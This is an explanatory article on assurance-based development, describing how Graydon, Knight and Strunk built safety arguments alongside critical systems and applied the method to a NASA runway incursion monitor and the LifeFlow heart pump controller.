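# Assurance-based development of critical systems: the work of Patrick Graydon, John Knight and Elisabeth Strunk

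## The method: building a system and its safety argument together

In assurance-based development (ABD), engineers build a critical system alongside the argument that it is dependable, and use the argument's unmet claims to guide their design choices. A critical system is one whose failure can cause serious harm, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes or a radiation therapy machine. Its dependability is the degree to which people can justifiably rely on it, including its safety, reliability and security. Graydon, Knight and Strunk introduced the method in *Assurance Based Development of Critical Systems* at the International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks (DSN) in Edinburgh in June 2007. That year they also published a companion chapter on software architecture in *Architecting Dependable Systems IV*, edited by de Lemos, Gacek and Romanovsky.

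### Assurance cases and the Goal Structuring Notation

A critical system usually has to go into service before there is a long record of how often it fails, so its makers must argue in advance that it will work. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, most of the rules that govern such systems require the makers to put that argument in writing. Engineers call this document an assurance case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines it as a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe.

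The argument matters as much as the evidence, because a reviewer can't tell from a folder of test results alone which claim each result supports, or whether the claims add up to safety. Long prose arguments are hard to check for the same reason. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents an argument as a diagram. In GSN, a goal is a claim that needs support, either from further goals or from evidence, which is called a solution. The table below shows a small invented case for a railway level crossing.

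| GSN element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | The barriers are down before any train reaches the crossing |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Trains on this line run at up to 120 km/h |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over detection of the train, then over the response |
| Sub-goal 1 | Rectangle | The sensors detect every train at least 1 km away |
| Solution for sub-goal 1 | Circle | Records of trials on the track |
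| Sub-goal 2 | Rectangle | The barriers are down within 25 seconds of detection |
| Solution for sub-goal 2 | Circle | Timing analysis of the control software and tests of the barrier motors |

At 120 km/h a train needs 30 seconds to cover the last kilometre, so the two sub-goals together support the main goal with five seconds to spare. If the railway raises the limit to 160 km/h, the train arrives after 22.5 seconds and the argument fails, although the equipment and the test results have not changed. This is why GSN has a separate element for context. In a later paper, Graydon argued that the authoritative definitions of this element can be read in several ways and contradict one another.

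GSN also has a symbol, a hollow diamond, for a goal that nobody has supported yet. Developers using ABD treat these goals as their list of remaining work, although a diamond left in a finished safety case is a defect.

### The authors

Knight joined the University of Virginia in 1981 from NASA's Langley Research Center (ICSE, *Speaker Biography*). In 1986 he and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (dblp, *John C. Knight*). The versions failed together more often than independence would predict. Knight and his students also worked on fitting formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets a precise specification, into ordinary software development (NASA, *FM Program*). Strunk took part in that work, and she and Knight studied how embedded software can reconfigure itself safely after a fault. By the time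 of the companion chapter she was at the Aerospace Corporation. Graydon went on to a career studying safety arguments. Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Michael Holloway, at NASA, examined twelve proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance cases and showed that every one could give implausible results on slightly altered versions of its own examples.

Strunk and Knight published *The essential synthesis of problem frames and assurance cases* (2006) as a workshop paper a year before the DSN paper, and later expanded it for a journal. Problem frames are a technique for analysing requirements that starts with the part of the world the software has to affect before turning to the software itself. ABD starts similarly, because its top goal comes from the system's requirements and the setting in which the system will operate.

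### The trouble with writing the argument last

Graydon and colleagues objected to the usual order of development. In the companion chapter, they write that architects tend to propose a structure that should deliver the required functions, sketch it in boxes and arrows, and then ask whether it will perform well enough, divide sensibly among the team and stay manageable in size. Developers often consider dependability only after the architecture is fixed. Others assume that a well-known design pattern provides it, or argue for it piecemeal as the project goes along.

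An example from the chapter shows what can go wrong. Suppose a component must fail at a rate below one in a thousand per unit of time, and the team plans to show this by testing. A record of passed tests is not enough to support the claim. The team also needs grounds to believe that:

- the component's specification is correct;
- the testers followed the test plan;
- the plan, if followed, demonstrates the failure rate in a statistically valid way;
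- the test cases are a random selection from the conditions the component will meet in use;
- the team recorded and reported all of this accurately.

A team that tests a system before writing its safety argument may well have picked its test cases by hand, because hand-picked cases are good at finding bugs. Those results cannot support a statistical claim about failure in service, so the team must spend some weeks testing again. If the team finds while writing the argument that the architecture cannot deliver the required reliability, it may have to redesign a system it thought was finished.

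Hall and Rapanotti make the same complaint in *Assurance-driven design in Problem Oriented Engineering* and extend it. They argue that developers who leave assurance to the end either find errors late or over-engineer the system, and that both are expensive. The companion chapter's account of ordinary practice relies on its authors' own experience rather than a survey of projects, so it does not establish how often late arguments cause rework.

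By 2007, other specialists already recommended that developers write a preliminary safety case early and update it from time to time. Graydon, Knight and Strunk tied the case more closely to development by having developers consult and extend it at every significant decision.

### The procedure

The DSN paper applies the procedure to development choices in general, meaning any decision about design, technology or process that changes the system and what its developers must argue about it. The companion chapter works through the same loop for architecture:

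1. The developers set down the dependability requirements and the given architecture, which is the larger system that the new one must fit into. For an autopilot, this fixes how sensor readings arrive and how commands reach the control surfaces. From the requirements they write the top goal of the assurance case, which covers what the system must do and how dependably it must do it.
2. They pick a goal that still lacks support. At the start there is only the top one.
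3. They list candidate choices that might meet the goal. The list should take in general design patterns, solutions from similar systems and options beyond the architect's personal experience. For each candidate they work out which functions and which evidence it would provide in this particular system.
4. They judge the candidates against seven criteria and select one.
5. They apply the choice to the system.
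6. They update the assurance case with a new piece of argument, which shows that the goal holds provided certain sub-goals hold. They check this piece for fallacies and ask whether later work can realistically satisfy the sub-goals.
7. They return to step 2 and take up another goal. If a goal proves unsatisfiable, they trace it to the choice that created it, replace that choice and re-examine the choices they made after it.

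Architectural work ends when the architect judges that every module is small and clear enough to hand to a designer. The developers settle any goals still open at that point through detailed design, coding and verification.

For most of the project, the assurance case contains claims about tests that nobody has run and proofs that nobody has written, and it commits the team to doing both. In Knight's *What Goes Wrong With Software Development And Why* (2011), work on the argument determines what evidence is needed, and work on the software supplies it. To keep the argument and the software consistent, the developers record each choice together with the evidence it should yield, a pairing that Graydon and colleagues call an ABD composite. If a manager later wants to drop a planned analysis, the team can look up which claim would lose its support.

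### The seven criteria

Any architect would consider most of the criteria in step 4, but several of them take on a different meaning when the project must also deliver an assurance case.

Functionality is the exception, as the developers check only whether anything would stop the system from doing its job. The second criterion is how much a choice restricts later ones. The developers look especially for choices that would rule out a technique they will need later to make the system dependable or to measure its dependability. The third criterion, evidence of dependability, is the centre of the method. A choice must produce evidence that, with a suitable argument, is enough to show that the goal is met.

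Cost includes both building the system and producing a satisfactory assurance case. A design is too expensive if the team can afford to build it but not to argue for it. In some regulated fields the case must also address cost, because developers must justify that they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practical. To be feasible, a choice must not prevent the team from completing either a usable system or a convincing case for it.

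Applicable standards can forbid a choice or limit the available evidence. For example, a standard might prescribe a programming language that lacks strong typing or a formal definition of its meaning, which makes certain automatic analyses of the code impossible. The last criterion, other non-functional requirements, covers anything else the stakeholders insist on, which can limit choices and evidence in much the same way.

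The criteria overlap, and the companion chapter gives no weights or formula for trading one against another, so the choice depends largely on judgement. Developers may reject a candidate for failing a single criterion, or modify it until it passes. Graydon and colleagues also accept that an experienced architect will often consider just one candidate, and then the criteria serve as a final check on a decision mostly made. Graydon and Knight (2008) later proposed a separate argument, in *Success Arguments Establishing Confidence in Software Development*, to address whether a whole project would stay within time and budget.

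### Four ways to build a brake controller

A slide presentation on the DSN paper by Maksimov, also titled *Assurance Based Development of Critical Systems*, illustrates the selection step with an anti-lock braking system. The developers could use:

- a single processor;
- two processors whose outputs the system compares;
- three processors that vote on the output;
- many processors on a real-time bus, a shared connection that delivers messages on a guaranteed schedule.

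The companion chapter discusses the pros and cons of the same four options for a light aircraft's autopilot, which must hold altitude with a chance of failure of about one in ten million over three hours. The developers might have to reject the single processor and the pair based on the evidence of dependability criterion, and the distributed design based on cost, which would leave the three voting processors.

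An illustrative calculation shows why the voting design does so much better. Suppose each processor has a chance *q* = 10⁻⁴ of failing during the flight, and failures are independent. A single processor misses the target by a factor of a thousand. Comparing two processors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is right, so the autopilot loses service if either fails, with a chance of about 2*q*, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. With three voting processors, it loses service only if at least two fail, with a chance of about 3*q*², or 3 × 10⁻⁸, which meets the target.

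The calculation covers only hardware. All three processors run the same program, so a defect in it can make all three fail at once, and voting doesn't protect against that. In the chapter, the developers therefore combine the redundant hardware with a rigorous software process and a comprehensive test plan, and they accept the combination only if the argument for both is adequate.

For the brakes, by contrast, two processors whose outputs are compared may be sufficient and cheaper if the top goal is to avoid dangerous braking commands rather than to keep the anti-lock function available at all times. When the processors disagree, the anti-lock system can shut down and leave the driver with ordinary brakes. Because the choice of hardware depends on the exact wording of the goal, it helps to write the goal down first.

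### What the authors claimed for it

Graydon and colleagues claim three benefits for ABD in the DSN paper. It gives developers confidence that the technologies they select will support the system's dependability goal. It lets them reserve expensive technology, such as formal verification, for the components whose assurance needs require it. It also makes it easier to detect potential assurance difficulties as they arise, rather than after development is complete, and so to avoid them.

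The second claim follows fairly directly from the way the method works. Each choice divides a goal for the whole system into goals for its parts, and a team that can see what each part has to guarantee can reserve its proofs for the parts where tests would not be convincing. The first claim needs more caution, because early in a project the developers are guessing whether later work will satisfy the sub-goals. In the companion chapter, Graydon, Knight and Strunk themselves call such an assessment speculative. They hold that a guess made against a written goal is still better than one based on experience and intuition alone. The third claim is only that the method makes difficulties easier to detect, so some may still come to light late.

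The chapter also claims that ABD makes development efficient enough to save resources on typical critical systems, but it gives no cost figures to support this. It concedes that too many variables affect a project to show that architectures chosen with the help of an assurance case will always be superior.

Earlier grants from NASA and the National Science Foundation had supported the work in the chapter. The National Science Foundation (2007) then gave the University of Virginia $65,000 to develop the method between September 2007 and August 2008. The award's summary repeats the aim of using formal verification only where a component needs it. It adds that when a system fails for reasons other than chance, investigators can search the assurance case for the faulty reasoning that led its developers to release it. In 2007 the only evidence for these claims was one extended example, software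 that warns pilots of danger on the runway.

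## First case: software that warns pilots of danger on the runway

The first case comes from a NASA research project, the Runway Incursion Prevention System. An incursion happens when something on the ground, such as a truck or a taxiing aircraft, endangers or comes too close to an aircraft that is taking off, landing or about to do either. Jones writes in *Runway Incursion Prevention System Simulation Evaluation* that the system was meant to give crews a clearer picture of the airport surface, so that they avoid blunders, and to alert them to conflicts on the runway. Graydon, Knight and Strunk applied ABD to the Runway Safety Monitor, a component that produces the alerts.

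### What the monitor does

Lockheed Martin had already written the monitor for NASA, and *Runway Safety Monitor Algorithm for Runway Incursion Detection and Alerting* (Green, 2002) describes how it works. It runs on board an aircraft, which engineers call ownship. About once a second, it receives by radio data link the identity, position, altitude, speed and heading of each of the other aircraft and vehicles at the airport. Some of the positions come from ground radar, and others from Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which aircraft broadcast their own positions.

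The monitor tracks everything in a box of space around the runway that the pilot's aircraft is using. When NASA flew the system at Dallas/Fort Worth in autumn 2000, the box extended 220 feet beyond each side of the runway, 400 feet up and about 1.1 nautical miles past each end. The monitor assigns a state, such as taxiing, takeoff roll or landing, to the pilot's aircraft and everything else in the box, and looks up each pair of states in a table. If the pilot's aircraft is on its takeoff roll and a truck is crossing the runway ahead, for example, the monitor raises an alert because the distance between them is shrinking. The pilot sees and hears a single kind of warning, which means an incursion is already under way, and then decides how to avoid a collision.

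In Dallas, four airline captains flew 47 test runs in a NASA Boeing 757, with a van in place of the other aircraft. The monitor raised an alert in 43 of them, usually about a second after the incursion began. Bad traffic data caused all four misses. In three runs the van's ADS-B position stopped updating, so the van appeared to be standing still off the runway. In the fourth, the data showed two copies of the van in different places.

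### Two assumed requirements

Maksimov's slides on the paper by Graydon and colleagues give two requirements, which the example assumes:

- If the data are good enough, the monitor must detect an incursion involving ownship within *t* time units of its start, with a probability of at least *P*₀.
- If the data are not good enough, the monitor must report its own failure within *u* time units, with a probability of at least *P*₁.

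The version Green describes has no equivalent of the second requirement. It has only one type of alert, and when traffic data are unavailable it does nothing until the next call. A pilot could therefore take silence to mean the runway is clear.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the chance that the data are inadequate when an incursion happens. The probability that the pilot gets neither a timely alert nor a timely failure report is then at most (1 − *d*)(1 − *P*₀) + *d*(1 − *P*₁). In Dallas, bad data led to a miss in 4 of 47 runs, so we can take *d* as 0.085. If *P*₀ is 0.99 and the monitor never reports its own failures (*P*₁ = 0), the bound is 9.4%. Raising *P*₀ to 0.999 only lowers it to 8.6%, whereas keeping *P*₀ at 0.99 and raising *P*₁ to 0.99 lowers it to 1%.

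The requirements also don't limit false alarms, so a monitor that sounded all the time would satisfy the first requirement. Green's team aimed for no false alarms, because pilots stop trusting a system that produces them.

It is also unclear when an incursion starts. An aircraft that is about to take off can already be part of one, but the monitor can't detect another aircraft's intention to take off until that aircraft is well into its takeoff roll. Unless the developers count data that lacks this intention as inadequate, some incursions will begin before any software could detect them, and a short *t* will be impossible to meet.

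### Choice 1: sequential code that checks its own data

Graydon and colleagues first chose the overall structure of the program. To meet the time limits, they considered sequential code, which does one thing after another, and concurrent code, in which several tasks run side by side. To deal with corrupt or missing data, they considered having a module signal an event or run a time-out. They chose sequential code and made each module responsible for detecting and reporting errors in the data it handles.

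The slides give no reason for the choice, but sequential code would simplify the assurance case. The longest time the code can take is the sum of the longest times for its steps, so the team can analyze each step separately and compare the total with the deadline. Concurrent tasks can delay one another, so the team would have to show that no combination of delays could make the software miss its deadline.

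Concurrency would also help little here, because the monitor spends much of its time waiting for data. Green explains that a vehicle must be in the box for two successive scans before the monitor can calculate its movement. If a vehicle enters just after a scan, almost two seconds may pass before the monitor can assess it, however fast the code runs.

If each module checks its own data, a module that runs only when a report arrives can't detect that reports have stopped, so some part of the program has to run on a clock. The limit *u* is the longest that part can wait before reporting a failure.

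### Choice 2: an architecture for detecting failures

After the first choice, goal G4, which concerns detecting failures, is open. The slides list three ways to meet it: a new architectural pattern, an object-oriented architecture, or functional decomposition, which divides a program according to the tasks it performs. The slides do not mark which one the developers picked.

The developers most likely chose functional decomposition. The next goal discussed, G4.8, belongs to a traffic position component, which tracks where other aircraft are. Judging by its number, the developers probably split G4 into at least eight sub-goals, which would fit a design where each function has to detect its own failures. An object-oriented design could also contain such a component, so this evidence is not conclusive.

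Splitting the goal makes it more manageable, but the sub-goals support G4 only if the connections between modules also work. If the traffic position component detects a bad report but the next module does not act on its warning, the pilot will hear nothing, even though every component may have detected its own failures. The assurance case therefore needs a claim that each module's failure reports reach the cockpit.

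### Choice 3: wrong positions from other aircraft

Goal G4.8 requires the traffic position component to detect inadequate information from ADS-B. Graydon and colleagues identify three causes: another aircraft may report incorrect data, the data may be corrupted in transmission, or the data may be stale because no update has arrived. The developers could use reasonableness criteria to reject reports that make no physical sense, or add a second source of information, such as radar or a camera, and compare the two. The slides again do not show which option the developers chose.

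Four errors that Green recorded in Dallas show how the two options differ.

| Error in the traffic data | Reasonableness check | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| The van's altitude jumps between ground level and over 4,000 feet | Catches it, because a van can't climb | Catches it |
| The van's position stops updating while it is off the runway | Misses it, because a parked van is plausible | Catches it if the second source sees the van move |
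| Two copies of the van appear in different places | Catches it, but can't always tell which copy is right | Can help to show which copy is right |
| The van has the same flight number as ownship | Catches it if the program compares their positions | Catches it, because it shows another vehicle |

Frozen positions caused three of the four missed alerts. A check on the position alone would not have caught the frozen positions. A check on the age of each report could have, but the Dallas data did not show when each position had last changed. Partly for this reason, Green recommended adding a time stamp to every position.

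The developers would then have to decide how old a report could be and still be used. The software on the Boeing 757 kept reports for up to four seconds. At 45 knots, the fastest speed that the monitor treated as taxiing, a vehicle covers about 300 feet in that time, enough to cross the 220-foot margin and reach the runway.

A second source would help more, but it would cost more and create problems of its own. If ground radar data reach the aircraft over the same link as the ADS-B reports, a single fault in that link can cut off both. When the two sources disagree, the monitor may be unable to determine which is correct. This weakness is less serious than it would be if the monitor had to work out the van's true position, because the second requirement is only that it report a failure.

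Green concluded that the algorithm could do nothing about missing updates and that the only remedy was a more reliable data link. That is true if the monitor must detect the incursion even when updates are missing. But the assumed requirements also allow it to warn the pilot that it lacks the data to do so. The underlying problem remains. In *Runway Occupancy Awareness (ROA)*, a manual page for a newer cockpit warning function, Garmin tells pilots that alerts depend on ADS-B data from other traffic.

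### Choice 4: proving one component correct

The fourth choice addresses goal G4.8.4, a sub-goal of G4.8. Graydon and colleagues use a fully verified implementation of the traffic position component, which the slides describe as the easiest choice. The slides do not state the goal, but it presumably concerns whether the component's code performs its checks correctly.

Here the example illustrates the claim that developers can reserve formal verification for the parts that need it. The chain of goals runs from a requirement for the whole monitor down to one component with a fairly narrow task.

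Whether the component needs a proof depends on *P*₁, which the example doesn't specify. If the component had to catch only 90% of bad reports, 29 randomly chosen test cases without a miss would support the claim with 95% confidence. If it had to catch 99.999%, about 300,000 cases would be needed. Crews flew 467 runs in Jones's simulator study, but a computer could run 300,000 tests of a single component. The test cases would have to resemble the errors that occur in service, though, and Green's team met many errors in Dallas that it had not expected.

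Verifying more than one component was also demanding. Siminiceanu and Ciardo (2006), in *Formal verification of the NASA runway safety monitor*, had used model checking, an automatic method that explores every state a model of a system can reach. They simplified the monitor heavily by dividing the space around the runway into a coarse grid, including only two aircraft and assuming that the data were always correct. The model still had 6.7 × 10⁴² reachable states and pushed their computing resources to the limit. Attempts with two other tools ran out of memory.

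But their results also show a risk in confining proof to one component. They found several obscure scenarios that could be hazardous, and Lockheed Martin's engineers took corrective action. The problems lay in the monitor's conceptual design, which the model checkers tested with perfect data. Proving the traffic position component correct would not have revealed them, because that component can report every position correctly while the detection logic produces the wrong result. ABD directs proof to the right component only if the assurance case has identified where the serious doubts are.

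### Going back on a choice

The slides describe replacing an earlier choice only in general terms, but the third choice offers a realistic example. The developers might pick reasonableness checks and then try to show that the component will detect frozen positions within *u*. The checks can't support that claim, because a frozen position can look reasonable and the reports have no time stamps.

The developers would trace the goal back to choice 3 and add radar as a second source. They would then have to:

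- replace the part of the argument that relies on reasonableness checks alone;
- add claims that the radar covers the whole runway and does not fail together with ADS-B;
- revise the component's specification, since it now has to compare two sources, and redo any proof based on the old one;
- check that sequential code can still meet the deadlines when the two sources update at different times.

The developers could probably keep the division into functions. But if they had already finished the proof, they could lose much of that effort. Before proving the component's code, they would do better to ask whether the component can detect frozen positions.

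### How much the example can prove

Graydon and colleagues call the example a case study of the method's use. It shows that developers can get from a requirement for a whole system to a decision about one component, with a stated goal at each step, but it can't show that the resulting monitor is better, partly because a monitor already existed. Green's program ran a set of functions in a fixed order after each traffic scan, so the choice of sequential code matches a design that Lockheed Martin had reached without ABD. If the second choice was functional decomposition, that would match the design too.

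The third choice may also look more impressive in hindsight than it was. Stale and incorrect position reports were the main problem in Dallas, and Green had published the results five years before the DSN paper, so anyone who had read them would know to write a goal about bad ADS-B data. It is more interesting to ask whether ABD could have led the original engineers to that goal before the flights, when they did not yet expect these errors. To test this, researchers could give the monitor's requirements to several teams that had not seen the flight results, have half of them use ABD, and compare which data errors each team planned for and how much the work cost.

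## Second case: control software for an artificial heart pump

Graydon, Knight and Strunk had reworked the design of an existing runway monitor. For the next trial, Graydon and Knight developed new software, the controller of an artificial heart pump called LifeFlow, together with a full argument for it. By then they had extended ABD to cover running the project as well as designing the system.

### A second argument, about the project

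An assurance case can commit a team to more proofs and tests than it has the resources to complete. Graydon and Knight meant their success argument to address this problem. In it, developers explain why they expect the project to meet an acceptable balance of goals. They can cite any evidence that would help convince a sceptic. Graydon and Knight used an example from industry to show how such an argument can expose flaws in a planned process. They also used success arguments to analyse the reasoning behind two well-known ways of organising software projects, the Spiral model and Extreme Programming.

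The fitness argument is the argument that the finished software is fit for use in its intended setting. In *Software Process Synthesis in Assurance Based Development*, Graydon and Knight (2009) connected the two arguments through process synthesis, in which developers work out the project's detailed steps from what they will need to argue. They presented this work at a European conference in April 2010 as *Software Process Synthesis in Assurance Based Development of Dependable Systems*.

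In his 2011 talk, Knight showed both arguments creating obligations for developers, whose work in turn supports both arguments. The success argument shrinks as the fitness argument grows. For example, a team may need to show that its code computes the right results. At first there is no code, so the fitness argument contains only an unsupported goal. The success argument gives reasons to expect the team to meet that goal: the programming language suits formal proof, one engineer has done such proofs before, and the schedule allows three months. When the proof is finished, it goes into the fitness argument as evidence, and the team no longer needs those reasons. If the proof tools are too slow, the success argument fails first, while there is still time to change the plan.

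### The pump and its controller

LifeFlow is a left ventricular assist device, a pump that helps the heart's left ventricle send blood around the body. Its designers meant it to treat heart failure for 10 to 20 years. Magnets hold its rotating impeller clear of the casing, which should damage fewer blood cells than mechanical bearings and so reduce the risk of clots. The pump's engineers describe the magnets in Allaire, Jiang, Kailasan and colleagues (2014), *Magnetic Bearing System for Left Ventricular Assist Artificial Heart Pump*. The rotor is 8 mm across, sits in a 10 mm bore and turns about 7,000 times a minute.

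Permanent magnets alone can't hold the impeller steady. In LifeFlow they keep it centred along the length of the pump, but if it drifts sideways they pull it towards the wall, more strongly the further it drifts. Electromagnets have to pull it back, and the software sets their currents.

Graydon, Knight and Yin, in *Practical Limits on Software Dependability* (2010), list the requirements. The controller must run 5,000 times a second, so each update has 200 microseconds, and there are about 43 updates per turn of the impeller. In each one, the software reads the impeller's position, decides whether it must switch to other settings because a coil has failed, calculates new currents and sends them out. The calculation is:

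*y*ₖ = *D* *x*ₖ + *E* *u*ₖ

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *A* *x*ₖ + *B* *u*ₖ

Here *u*ₖ is the measured position at update *k*, and *y*ₖ is the set of target currents. The controller's state, *x*ₖ, is a list of 16 numbers that it carries from one update to the next. The settings *A*, *B*, *D* and *E* are tables of numbers that engineers work out in advance.

The last requirement limits the controller to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation. At that rate, a patient who used the pump for 20 years would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of a failure.

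### Why testing alone could not show the failure rate

If failures occur at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the team needs a test that a controller with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*λT*) to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/*λ*, or 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one device. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same rule, and a figure of 4.6 billion hours for 99% confidence.

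Even with a thousand controllers running at once, the test would take 342 years. If they ran for one year without a failure, the team could claim only a failure rate below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, at which a patient could face a 6% chance of failure over 20 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also considered running tests faster than real time. They found that this helps only with systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run very quickly. To finish LifeFlow's test in a year on one machine, each 200-microsecond update would have to take less than a nanosecond.

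As with the runway monitor, testers would also have to notice every failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use, which for a heart pump means a mix of rest, exercise and falls. The team therefore had to rely mainly on other kinds of evidence.

### How the team built the software

The team first wrote a formal specification in PVS, a mathematical language with its own proof checker, and argued informally that it captured the requirements. Graydon then wrote the program in SPARK Ada, a restricted form of the Ada programming language designed for automatic analysis. Only 579 of the program's 2,510 lines performed the control calculations, and much of the rest dealt with the microcontroller's hardware.

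A design decision can remove some claims from an argument and add others. For example, the team ran the program directly on the microcontroller, without an operating system, so it did not have to find one it could justifiably trust. But it had to write its own startup routine, which took 106 assembly-language instructions, and two routines for copying and filling memory. The team could not prove these correct with the SPARK tools, so it had to rely on inspection and testing.

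To prove that the main program matched the PVS specification, the team used Echo, a method that Yin and Knight developed. Knight (2009), in *Echo*, explains that it divides the proof into two parts:

1. The SPARK tools prove that the code matches its annotations, which are precise statements of what each part does.
2. Another tool extracts a more abstract specification from the annotated code, and the team proves in PVS that the extracted specification implies the original one.

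If the code is too complicated to verify, the developers first transform it into a simpler program that behaves identically. Yin and Knight (2010), in *Formal Verification of Large Software Systems*, also split the second proof into a separate lemma for each element of the specification, to keep it manageable for larger programs.

There is some evidence that Echo finds mistakes. In *Finally*, Knight (2013) reports an experiment in which researchers planted 15 simple defects in an encryption program. Echo exposed 14, and the other was harmless. That is encouraging, but encryption software, unlike the pump's control software, does no floating-point arithmetic and controls no moving parts.

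Echo does not verify timing either. The team used a separate tool to calculate the longest time each task could take and check that it fitted the schedule. Another tool checked that the program would not run out of stack memory.

### The unfinished tests and the unfinished pump

For the requirements other than timing, the Echo proof and functional testing independently supported the fitness argument. The testing followed a standard called Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the program must switch settings when either of two coils fails, the tests must include no failure, a failure of the first coil alone and a failure of the second alone.

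The team planned these tests but lacked the resources to complete them. Graydon and colleagues disclose this and explain that they analysed the argument as if the tests had been completed and produced the expected evidence. If the tests had proved impossible, they would have revised the plan and might have ended up with weaker evidence.

AdaCore, which supported the project and makes the compiler that the team used, gives a different impression. According to its *ECHO*, the formal verification "complements" the MC/DC testing, and together they provide high confidence that the controller is as free of defects as is practical. That describes the plan, but in their 2010 paper the developers could report only the proof as complete.

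The missing tests matter most for the parts that Echo did not cover. For example, functional and integration testing were the only planned checks for errors introduced by the compiler. The missing tests also raise a question about process synthesis, in which a success argument should give reasons to believe that the team has the resources to carry out its plan. This team did not, and Graydon and colleagues do not say in the review whether the success argument had revealed this problem beforehand.

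The pump remained unfinished too. ROMAC, the University of Virginia laboratory behind LifeFlow, built a plastic model to measure the flow, with a shaft instead of magnetic bearings, and a separate rig to test the magnets, and planned to combine the two. In *INTRODUCING*, a Healthcare Global interview, Knight said the project was on hold because nobody had found a manufacturer able to make the intricate impeller and casing. Allaire and colleagues later wrote that the complete pump was never built for lack of funds. They tested the magnets with a simple, standard type of controller and do not mention Graydon's program. There is therefore no record of the software's use in patients to check the argument against.

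### The 2010 review of the fitness argument

The finished fitness argument contained 348 GSN elements. Graydon and colleagues searched it for two kinds of weakness: assumptions, and reasoning steps whose premises do not guarantee the conclusion. For each weakness, they identified the general limitation behind it, judged its effect on the LifeFlow argument and listed possible remedies. They found 11 limitations but did not claim the list was complete.

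| Limitation | How it affected LifeFlow |
|---|---|
| Correct requirements | 336 of the 348 elements assumed them |
| Communication between people | The argument cited 16 documents written wholly or partly in natural language |
| Understanding of formal languages | No tool could check the PVS specification against anything more authoritative |
| Reviews and inspections | The team relied on them for seven items, including the startup code |
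| Compliance with protocols | A mistake in managing versions could mean that the team had tested the wrong program |
| Unqualified tools | The argument appealed 14 times to the correct use of a correct tool |
| Incomplete hardware models | The team couldn't prove that a loop waiting for a sensor reading would end in time |
| Low-level code | The startup and memory routines needed inspection and testing instead of proof |
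| Floating-point arithmetic | The team assumed that the calculations were precise enough |
| Testing | Tests can't cover every input, and faulty test tools can hide errors |
| Human assessment | A flaw in the argument could make confidence in the software unjustified |

Graydon and colleagues found three themes in the list: dependence on fallible people, incomplete or immature tools, and techniques that can't in practice ensure the required dependability. They expected time and investment to help only where immature tools were the whole problem.

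The counts show how often the argument relied on something, but not how risky that reliance was. Among the 14 appeals to tools, the compiler counts the same as the tool that simplified code for Echo, although a defect in the compiler could put an error into the pump, while a defect in the simplification tool would probably just make a proof fail.

### Correct requirements

The requirements affect 97% of the elements because the argument begins by defining fitness for use as meeting the stated requirements, and almost everything below that definition shows that the software meets them. Only an appeal to integration testing could support the claim of fitness without assuming that the requirements were right.

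Echo can establish that the program multiplies correctly by the tables of settings *A*, *B*, *D* and *E*, but not that those settings will keep the impeller centred, which depends on how the pump behaves. Allaire and colleagues calculated that flowing blood affects the impeller's sideways movement about as strongly as the magnets do. They obtained the blood's effect from a computer simulation, and without a complete pump they could not measure it together with the magnets' effect. If the simulation were wrong, every proof about the program could succeed and the impeller could still hit the wall.

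Prototypes and clearer ways of writing requirements can reduce such errors, but Graydon and colleagues knew of no technique that could show that requirements were adequate. Requirements for embedded software come from the design of the larger system, so they are only as trustworthy as the hazard analysis and other work behind them.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers store most fractional numbers approximately. LifeFlow's program used single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits, but Echo treated them as exact real numbers within a limited range. Echo could therefore detect that the program added where it should have multiplied, but it couldn't detect that rounding had made a result too inaccurate.

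Small errors can matter when a program uses each result to calculate the next. A controller might store the number 1 and add 0.00000005 at every update. After an hour, or 18 million updates, the total should be 1.9. In single precision, the next number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the stored total rounds back to 1 at every update. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not reveal this error.

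Whether anything similar could happen in LifeFlow depends on its settings and the size of its numbers. The team assumed single precision was adequate. A method for including rounding in proofs already existed, but researchers had demonstrated it only on small C programs. Knight later suggested switching to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point. That would make the rounding easier to analyse, but the team would still need to choose enough digits.

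### Human judgement of the argument

Even with perfect evidence, someone has to decide whether the argument is sound. PVS can check a mathematical proof, but it can't check whether passing a set of tests is a good reason to believe that a requirement holds.

In the LifeFlow argument, a reviewer would have to judge whether the proof and the tests were independent. Both start from the same requirements document. If the people who wrote the specification and the people who wrote the tests misread a sentence in the same way, the program could pass both despite the error. A separate test team makes this less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

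The failure rate is even harder to judge, because neither a proof of correctness nor MC/DC testing produces one. A reviewer has to decide whether the two together justify a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Structured review methods and lists of common fallacies can help reviewers find mistakes, but Graydon and colleagues knew of no method that could establish that an argument was sound. Later attempts to calculate confidence in arguments have had their own problems.

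### What the case supports

Graydon and colleagues conclude that an assurance argument shows precisely what a system's dependability depends on. The LifeFlow review is good evidence for the weaker claim that, without the argument, it would have been easy to overlook how much depended on the compiler or the precision of the arithmetic. Finding these weaknesses did not remove them. Graydon and colleagues recommend compensating with complementary evidence, as the team planned to do by combining proof with tests.

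It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from ABD. The review examined a finished argument, so a team that wrote its argument after the software could have done the same review. As with the runway monitor, there was no comparison project to show whether ABD exposed problems earlier than ordinary development would have. The developers were also assessing their own method. They used the best software technology they could think of, so any strengths of the program may owe more to SPARK, Echo and the people involved than to ABD.

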